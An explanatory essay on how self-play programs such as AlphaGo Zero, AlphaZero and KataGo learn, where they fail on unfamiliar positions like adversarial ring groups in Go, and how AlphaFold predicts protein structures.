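Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The researchers think this suggests that the self-taught program may play qualitatively differently from humans.

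Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already familiar to human players. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the work, recalls that all the human joseki appeared during the 40 days of training. AlphaGo Zero couldn't have copied them, because its training data contained no human games. It also understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn this type of capture, which can run across the whole board, early on. Plaat writes in *Learning to Play* (2020) that human players, in turn, study AlphaGo's unusual moves for ideas.

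### The same method in chess

A more general version, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing and judging positions better.

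AlphaZero also discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself. In 1,200 further games against Stockfish that started from these openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. These results show that it could play many kinds of chess, but not how well it would play from unfamiliar positions, because it had often played all 12 openings in training.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) presents KataGo, a separate program that also starts from random play and uses no human games, so the method does not depend on one company's code. Generating the data can take a lot of computing, though. The same paper estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run would have taken one of Google's specialised AI chips about 41 years.

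Even tens of millions of games cover only the positions that self-play tends to reach. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, compared chess games that a program played against itself under different search settings. With the standard search, both sides played well, but most games followed the same pattern of early exchanges and a drawn endgame. Joshi then changed the search to assume a weaker opponent. The quality of play fell, but the games were full of trapped pieces, sacrifices and other complications, including positions that the network evaluated badly. Strong self-play can therefore leave gaps in the training data, and an opponent may be able to steer the game into positions that the data doesn't cover well.

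### How much search adds to a trained network

AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without search. With search, the large version had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Still, the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which used search and was rated 3,144.

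Chess programs show a smaller but still large difference. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, play in a tournament with and without search. These were their Elo ratings:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
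|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

These comparisons don't measure what search contributes during training. AlphaGo Zero's network learned its moves from search results, so it keeps some of the benefit of search even when search is turned off.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how far this transfer from search to network can go. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. Producing the resulting 15 billion estimates one at a time would have taken Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once and picks the best, without looking at any of the opponent's replies.

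The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the chess site Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain its success on new positions. But most of its tests used the same kind of chess as its training data, so they show little about out-of-distribution play.

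The network remained weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates, with a tournament rating of 2,299 compared with 2,711. Because it did not look ahead, it could also fail to finish games it was winning. In a completely won position, many moves have an estimated winning chance close to 100%, so the network could keep switching from one winning plan to another. The researchers had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the player they tested was not entirely free of search.

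*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela Chess Zero team, describes training a network on data labelled by a search program as distilling the search algorithm into the network. Ruoss and colleagues do not expect a network trained this way to become much better than the program that labels its data. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, by contrast, each better network makes the next search stronger, so the training data improves along with the network.

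### Imitators that outplay their examples

A network can sometimes surpass the players it imitates even without search or self-play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human chess games from Lichess. The models saw only the moves and the result, not the board or the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000, another from players rated up to 1,300, and a third from players rated up to 1,500. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it learned from.

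The models did better than their examples only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model picks moves from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move, and close to 0 it almost always picks the most probable one.

Suppose 100 players face the same position. Forty find the right move, and the other 60 make ten different mistakes, with six players making each. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 6%. At a temperature of 1, it goes wrong 60% of the time, as the players do. Near 0, it in effect takes a vote among the players and always plays the right move, because their errors are split among ten other moves. Zhang and colleagues proved, for an idealised version of this situation, that a model at a temperature of 1 cannot do better than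 the best of its examples.

The vote fails if the 60 players all make the same mistake, because the model will then make it every time. This may be why the third model did not improve on its examples. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the games that included players rated up to 1,500. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 with more random errors, but a player rated 1,500 does not play like a careless player rated 2,000.

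The gains also came mostly from a small number of positions, as expected if the models were avoiding blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues say this is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The models outplayed the people whose games they were trained on while choosing moves that such players often make.

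Averaging out errors is one of three ways a model can surpass its sources, according to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which calls it skill denoising. The other two are skill selection and skill generalisation. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts who each knew different things, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped models do better than any single expert.

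AlphaGo Zero's first games were random. To improve, it needed the rules to determine which of those games were wins, and a search that used those results to find better moves for the network to learn. A majority vote can't account for this progress, because averaging random players produces another random player.

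## Where game-playing programs fail on unfamiliar positions

AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and both those games and its matches started from an empty board. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish between programs that are champions and programs that are experts. A champion wins from the starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering each game towards positions it handles well, while an expert finds the best move in every legal position. Matches against professionals test whether a program is a champion more than whether it is an expert, because many legal positions almost never come up when both sides are trying to play well.

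### Circular groups in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such positions by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by AlphaZero's method, but it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary.

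The new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates large rings of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed loop, then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

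Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games against the adversary. With 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, it still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped slowly: the adversary won 82% of 50 games against a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 against ten million, where each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

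People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. The attack worked in 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Others have used rings to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other strong programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

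David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from nearby points. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches without looping back, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is.

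Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a faulty count would rarely have hurt KataGo's results in training. The misjudgement also disappeared when Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded. Wu was a little over 70% confident in this explanation. If it is right, KataGo learned a shortcut that gives the correct count on nearly all its training data. The rings are legal, but they are out-of-distribution because self-play almost never produces them.

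### Retraining KataGo on the positions it lost

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions with rings. By May 2023 this training protected KataGo against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

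*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describes further attacks on KataGo. One new adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, but only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. Another, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against the stronger May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

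Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. To a human, the adversaries' attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

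In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings differ in size, number of liberties and contents, and that the network transfers too little of what it learns between these cases or from ordinary capturing races. The retraining seems to have added more kinds of ring to the data without producing a counting method that works for all of them.

Convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a transformer, a type of network in which every point can use information directly from every other point, and it also lost to rings. They suspect self-play itself is a cause, because playing only against an equal gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions. The KataGo project released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and describes them as stronger than all its earlier ones. The published attacks predate these models,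 so it is unclear how well the new models handle rings.

Despite these failures, KataGo is still strong in normal play. When it played Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, in a 2026 match, the organisers gave Shin a two-stone head start and a time advantage to make the contest roughly equal (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

### When similar positions have opposite answers

Rings are rare, so more examples might eventually cover them. Some games are hard instead because the winner depends on an exact calculation and similar positions don't reliably show who will win.

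In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If it is your turn and there are two heaps of two, you lose against correct play, because your opponent can copy each of your moves in the other heap. You also lose with heaps of 1, 2 and 3, since whatever you take, your opponent can leave two equal heaps. But if the heap of 3 had one counter fewer, you could win by taking the single counter and leaving your opponent two heaps of two.

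In Nim, the player to move loses if every column contains an even number of ones when the heap sizes are written in binary. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3, for example, are written 01, 10 and 11, so each column contains two ones. Changing a single heap always makes at least one column odd, so every position that differs from a losing one in just one heap is a winning one. A model that judged a losing position by its nearest neighbours would therefore call it winning. Hiding one heap can also remove all information about who is winning, whereas most of a Go board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

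Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and on larger versions with six and seven heaps. The value network correctly identified the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. A program that always answered "winning" would also score 90% with five heaps, because by Nim's binary rule exactly one in ten of those positions is lost for the player to move. With seven heaps, the moves the policy network rated highest were hardly better than random ones.

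Two control experiments help to locate the problem. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position, the tables picked the right move about twice as often as the policy network had after the same training on five heaps. The self-play loop can therefore learn Nim when it doesn't have to generalise from one position to another. Zhou and Riis also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

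The networks in these experiments were small, and a better design might do more. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page describes a network that also takes the previous position as input. If that position was a losing one, the network can compute a reply from the single heap that just changed, without combining all the heaps. This again builds part of the rule into the model, and it depends on a property specific to Nim.

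Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried both standard AlphaZero training and the same remedy on Chomp. Players of Chomp take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. In positions where an optimal move existed, the program with standard training chose one 61% of the time on a 9 by 10 grid and 47% of the time on a 10 by 11 grid. Showing the network the two previous positions along with the current one did not help.

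In the sample games on square boards, however, the program played perfectly. The first player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Rectangular boards lack this symmetry, and the program no longer played perfectly when one column was added.

Kong and colleagues also tested Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Compared with a solver that evaluates every position exactly, the program chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time. It made mistakes in all 60 of its games, and the first usually came within the opening two moves. This is partly because self-play training labels each position by who went on to win, which can be wrong. In 14% of the Connect Four positions where the player to move would have lost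 against perfect play, that player won because the opponent made a mistake.

Adding the solver's answers to the training helped a lot in Chomp. On the 10 by 11 board, the program then played all 60 self-play games perfectly, but it still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions that the researchers had reached by random moves. In Connect Four, the share of optimal moves rose only to 85%. These results come from one fairly small implementation, and a longer training run might well do better.

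### Carrying over the rules of chess, and carrying over judgement

AlphaZero doesn't have to learn which moves are legal, because the program around the network removes illegal ones. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network without this help so they could test whether it had learned the rules separately from how well it chose moves. The network had 270 million parameters and learned to imitate Stockfish's choice of move in about 525 million positions, much as in Ruoss and colleagues' work. It takes the current board as input and outputs a move, without search.

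The researchers removed from the training data every position that only pawn promotion can produce, such as one with three white queens, and then tested the network on positions of this kind. Its moves were always legal in familiar positions and were legal 97% to 99.6% of the time in the kinds that had been removed. The researchers also tested it on random boards with as many as 15 white knights and four white rooks. Its moves on these were still legal 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time, compared with 56% on ordinary test positions. The boards themselves may explain some of that drop, since a side with a dozen extra knights has many ways to win.

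Full games are a fairer test of judgement. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish and let it play on the website Lichess. Besides standard chess, the network played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces.

| Game | Legal moves in the tournament | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
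|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1,550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1,571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1,178 |

The network's Lichess ratings suggest that it plays Chess960 as well as standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because its human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings. The network did clearly worse in Chess960 against Stockfish, which searches the same way in both games. In Horde it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, even though it had never trained for Black's goal of capturing all of White's pieces, because its habit of capturing happens to suit that goal.

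The program's knowledge of the rules carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves. A knight moves the same way on every board, so the program could learn how knights move in Horde from the millions of training positions that contained one. Whether a particular knight move is good depends on the other pieces and on what counts as winning, and both had changed. The few illegal moves fit this explanation. In the puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, every illegal move was an attempt to move a piece that was shielding its own king, and whether such a move is legal depends on pieces elsewhere on the board.

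A player that makes legal moves 99% of the time will still make an illegal one in about a third of games if it plays 40 moves in each, and an opponent can provoke more. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 smaller chess networks that see only the list of moves so far and so have to work out where the pieces are. Their adversary always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. It drew an illegal move in 97% to 100% of games against networks trained on random games. One of these networks made an illegal move in only 17% of games when its opponent played the moves that the network itself rated most probable. As with KataGo, the network's results in ordinary play were a poor guide to its results against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

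### What more search repairs

Search can correct a bad judgement if the consequences appear soon enough in the lines it examines. Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness in KataGo, which they exploited with the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won much less often when KataGo searched more. Wu describes the weakness as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for search to fix than the rings.

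How quickly a search finds the winning move in Nim can depend heavily on the network that guides it. In one position, with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take all ten counters from the last heap. Zhou and Riis's policy network gave higher probabilities to several losing moves, though none was overwhelmingly favored. After 1,024 simulations, the winning move had received 0.3% of the visits. Its share rose to 54% after 65,536 simulations and 99% after four million.

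With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the last heap. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, and the search tried the winning move only about nine times in four million simulations. The low probability assigned to the winning move can't be the only reason. Even the shortest search tried it once, and a good evaluation at that point would have led to more visits, so the value network presumably misjudged the resulting position as well. The whole five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, about a thousandth of the number of simulations, so a program that worked through all of them would have found the winning move.

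Zhou and Riis describe a chess position from a game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. A conventional chess search, which doesn't rely on a policy network to prioritize moves, would typically find it almost at once.

In Go, the rings create this problem over a longer stretch of the game. KataGo's search stops most lines long before the capture and evaluates them with the value network, which wrongly scores them as comfortable wins for KataGo. More simulations mostly add more of these wrong scores until the capture is close enough for the search to reach it, and by then the ring is often beyond saving. Checking every continuation, as a program can in five-heap Nim, would avoid relying on the network, but Go has far too many continuations to check.

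## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and what Go and proteins have in common

After AlphaGo, DeepMind turned to proteins, the molecules that carry out much of the activity in living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Their order is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called its structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Some stretches coil into helices and others lie side by side as strands, so amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up touching.

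Reading a protein's sequence is easy, but determining its structure in a laboratory takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which presents AlphaFold 2, reports known structures for around 100,000 distinct proteins, compared with billions of known sequences. Biologists had tried for more than 50 years to predict a protein's structure from its sequence alone.

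A protein's structure can in principle be calculated from physics, because a protein normally settles into its most stable shape, the one with the lowest free energy. Older programs such as Rosetta look for that shape using an energy formula that people designed. But it is hard to write a formula that is both accurate and fast to compute, and there are far too many shapes to try. Hassabis and Manyika estimate that an average protein has about 10^300 possible shapes.

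### A network without a search tree

AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, is less like AlphaGo than Hassabis and Manyika make it sound. They say that AlphaFold learns patterns in amino acid sequences and then searches a tiny fraction of the possible shapes, much as AlphaGo considers only the most promising moves. Hassabis also presents protein folding as the first scientific problem DeepMind tackled once AlphaGo had shown that it could navigate a huge search space. But AlphaFold 2 calculates the positions of the atoms directly from its input, using a neural network that learned from laboratory structures and from an earlier network's predictions. It does not build a tree of candidate shapes or play games against itself. The blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here* contrasts this direct calculation with the best earlier models, which relied on an optimisation algorithm.

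Some steps do resemble search or optimisation on a small scale. Jumper and colleagues trained five versions of the network, ran all five on each protein and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score. A conventional physics program can then adjust the atoms' positions to remove impossible bond geometry, though this doesn't make the structure measurably more accurate.

### From a sequence to a structure

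AlphaFold 2 first searches databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion sequences, for related proteins from other organisms. It lines up their sequences position by position to form a multiple sequence alignment. If laboratories have solved the structures of any related proteins, the network can also receive up to four of those structures as templates.

The alignment is useful because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge, position 80 has a negative one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 12 negative would push the two apart and might ruin the protein, unless another mutation makes position 80 positive. Among 200 related sequences, 120 might be positive at position 12 and negative at position 80, another 70 might have the reverse, and only 10 might have the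 same charge at both positions. This pattern suggests that the two positions touch, even if nobody has determined the structure.

Researchers had used such patterns before AlphaFold. *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (2011) describes a method that calculates which positions are linked, converts the links into limits on distance and builds a structure that fits those limits. It produced reasonably accurate structures for 15 proteins and took less than an hour on a laptop for a medium-sized one. During AlphaFold 2's training, Jumper and colleagues hid or changed random entries in the alignments and had the network restore them. This encouraged it to learn how positions vary together instead of relying on a fixed formula.

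The largest part of the network, the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks that update two tables. One has a row for each sequence in the alignment and a column for each position. The other has an entry for each pair of positions, which comes to hold information such as the distance between them. Each block uses each table to update the other, so a developing estimate of the structure can affect how the network processes the alignment.

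The distances in the pair table also have to be possible in three dimensions. If A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. When the Evoformer updates the entry for A and C, it therefore uses the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. This is an inductive bias, like the minimum that Xu and colleagues built into their route-finding networks. It makes consistent distances easier to learn but doesn't guarantee them.

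Next, the structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them over several rounds. Although amino acids are linked in a chain, the module lets the pieces separate as they move so that every part of the structure can adjust at once. Small additional networks set the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one kind of amino acid to another.

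The whole network then runs again with its own output as additional input. To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein over four passes. The network found the structure of one protein, LmrP, within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging helices and strands through nearly all the blocks. In both cases it revised a single structure, whereas AlphaGo's tree search keeps many alternatives and can return to one it had explored little.

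AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicts how well the amino acid's distances to nearby ones will match the experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than the training data. On average, a chain's accuracy was almost equal to its score, but the correlation was 0.76, so the score for an individual protein can be misleading.

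### Training data and accuracy

AlphaFold was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, all dated April 2018 or earlier. *Structural biology* (2023) puts the archive's total at more than 170,000 entries, but many are near-duplicates, so there are fewer distinct proteins. The main part of the loss measures how far each predicted atom is from its true position, as seen from each amino acid in turn.

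Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions as new training examples. They trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. They gave the new network only parts of the chains and alignments, to make it harder to reproduce the old network's answers. Adding the predictions in this way improved accuracy considerably, although a network trained only on the archive was already very accurate.

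Like self-play, this method produces training data without human examples. But the rules of Go determine who won each self-play game, while the only check on a predicted structure was the network's own confidence. The network could therefore be trained on a wrong structure that it had predicted with high confidence.

The main test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Its 87 test cases were domains, compact units within proteins. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. This measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain so that a loose end does not dominate the result.

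Accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues tested the effect of removing two large sequence databases. Removing either one lowered accuracy by less than a point on a 100-point scale, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points on average and by more than 20 for a few proteins. The researchers suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape early on but depends on it much less when refining the details.

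### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. As Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, the model processes the alignment in only four simplified blocks. The 48 blocks that follow work mainly on the pair table. Proteins with few known relatives are still harder to predict.

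A diffusion module replaces the structure module. In training, it receives real structures whose atoms have been randomly displaced and learns to recover the true positions. It learns local chemistry from small displacements and the overall shape from large ones. To make a prediction, it starts with random atom positions and corrects them step by step.

AlphaFold 3 searches more than AlphaFold 2 because different random starts can give different structures. Abramson and colleagues normally generated 25 candidates and kept the one that ranked highest, mainly on confidence. Predictions of how antibodies bind to their targets were still improving after 1,000 random starts. This search relies on the network's own estimate of its accuracy, which is a less reliable check than the rules of a game.

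The diffusion module also tends to generate plausible structure for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The researchers reduced this problem by training the new model partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which usually represents such parts as long, loose loops. The new model still predicts static structures, not the range of shapes a protein takes as it moves.

### Evidence for a learned energy function

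In an interview for Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis said that AlphaFold 2 had learned something implicit about chemistry and physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed a more specific version in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They think the network has learned something like an energy function, a score that gets worse as a shape moves away from the true structure. In their account, the alignment supplies a rough starting shape, and the later layers adjust it to improve the score. They don't claim that the score is a literal physical energy.

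If they are right, AlphaFold should be able to judge a proposed structure without an alignment, even when it could not have found that structure itself. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate structures of varying quality, called decoys. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, after blanking out the decoy's sequence and removing most of its side-chain atoms. They then combined AlphaFold's confidence with a measure of how closely its output matched the decoy.

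The resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. DeepAccNet, a specialised neural network, reached 0.831, and Rosetta's energy formula reached 0.760. Without a template or an alignment, AlphaFold predicted these proteins poorly. Its structures had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.408 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 generally means the same overall fold. This poor performance makes it unlikely that the network had memorised each sequence's structure. AlphaFold also ranked candidate structures for the CASP14 proteins better than any of the specialised methods in the contest, and the true structures of those proteins were newer than its training data.

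Roney and Ovchinnikov also added the search that AlphaFold lacks. They used one copy of the network to generate candidate structures and another to score them, and repeatedly changed the first copy's input to raise the score. When no alignments were provided, this search clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins. In other cases it got stuck on a poor structure, but that structure had a low confidence score. So AlphaFold's difficulty with these 50 proteins came at least partly from failing to find a good structure, not from failing to recognise one.

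Roney and Ovchinnikov had blanked out the decoys' sequences because AlphaFold was overconfident in a decoy whose sequence closely matched the target's. That overconfidence fits the hypothesis less well, because a physical energy would depend only on the target's own sequence and the proposed shape.

### The case for retrieval

Skolnick, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaFold 2*, call the program a very sophisticated fold recognition algorithm. On this reading, it mainly identifies which known structures a new sequence resembles, then adapts them and repacks the side chains. This could work for almost any single domain if the archive of known structures already contains every basic shape. Skolnick, Zhou and Brylinski (2012) had argued in *Further evidence for the likely completeness of the library* that it probably does. They found close counterparts there for most of the structures other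 researchers had said were missing.

The CASP14 result is impressive whether AlphaFold blends what it learned from similar examples or uses an energy function, and a correct structure for a protein outside the training data is a new result in either case. If Skolnick and colleagues are right, AlphaFold is blending, which is interpolation in a loose sense. With an energy function, it could also recognise a good structure unlike any in the archive. But if the archive is nearly complete, tests on natural single domains can hardly show which explanation is right, because both predict success on them.

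The readings differ more clearly on proteins that researchers design from scratch. Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani note in *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics* that a learned energy function could help predict such proteins, which may have neither relatives nor templates. Retrieval should fail when a design's overall shape or local pieces are unlike those in the archive. The readings also differ on damaging mutations. If AlphaFold uses an accurate energy function, a mutation that destroys a fold should change the predicted structure or at least lower the confidence. If it relies on retrieval, the prediction may stay the same as long as the sequence still looks like a member of its family. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports failures of this kind.

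*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) is often cited against the physical reading. It showed that the intermediate structures of AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs are a poor guide to how proteins actually fold. A trivial method based on features such as chain length predicted the folding pathway better. This rules out the idea that AlphaFold simulates folding, but it is weaker evidence against the energy hypothesis, since a program can score final structures well and still reach them through steps that real proteins don't follow.

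Two studies from 2026 examined the internal workings of OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern in the network's internal numbers that represents electric charge. When they changed these numbers in the early blocks so that two neighbouring helices appeared to have opposite charges, the network in some cases predicted a hairpin, which is two strands lying side by side. In ESMFold, a related program, giving both strands of a real hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 Å further apart in the predicted structure. The networks therefore use charge in the way physics would suggest, but they could have learned this from the many known structures in which facing strands have opposite charges, so the result doesn't show whether they learned general physics or patterns in those structures.

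Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (*Match and Correct*, 2026) used the pair table after each block to estimate the distances between amino acids in OpenFold's final structure. The overall fold was usually recognisable by the ninth block. Accuracy then levelled off between about the 18th and 33rd blocks before rising again. They suggest that the network alternates between matching evolutionary information and correcting the geometry, and point out that fold recognition and a learned energy function are not mutually exclusive. AlphaFold could retrieve a rough shape and then use a learned score to refine it, which would explain why it needs the alignment mostly at the start.

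### What makes a problem suitable

In his Nobel Prize lecture, Hassabis (2024) listed three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go and protein structure prediction both meet these conditions, but in different ways.

| Condition | Go | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|
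| Vast space | About 10^170 positions | About 10^300 shapes for an average protein |
| Clear objective | Win under the rules | Match the structure found by experiment |
| Data or simulator | Exact simulator: the rules allow unlimited games | Decades of laboratory structures and billions of sequences shaped by evolution |

In Go, a program can always use the rules to score a finished game, so the objective is available whenever it's needed. For proteins, Hassabis and Manyika mention minimising free energy as an example of an objective, but Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 to match given structures, either from laboratories or from the earlier network. Researchers can measure a prediction's accuracy only after a laboratory has solved the protein's structure. For a new protein, AlphaFold has only its own confidence score, so it can't test its answer as AlphaGo can by playing a line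 out to the end.

The simulator also lets a Go program produce new data about its own weak spots, as KataGo's developers did with rings. Nobody can produce accurate protein structures on demand, and AlphaFold depended on decades of experimental work (Rothman, 2023, *Starting at Go*). But AlphaFold also uses a source of information that has no counterpart in Go. Mutations that ruined an important protein usually died out, so the surviving sequences are a record of which changes the protein can tolerate. The alignment gives AlphaFold this record for the protein it has to predict, so it often has some information about a protein that was missing from its training data.

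Go and protein structure prediction are both bounded domains, with a fixed form for questions and answers and a clear measure of success. AlphaFold 2, for example, always receives a sequence and returns coordinates. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, stresses how specialised the successful protein models are. By contrast, people can ask a language model an endless variety of questions, and LeCun argues that some will always fall outside its training.

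Hassabis's conditions do not guarantee that the training data cover every case that matters. KataGo, for example, had an exact simulator and still lost to opponents that exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

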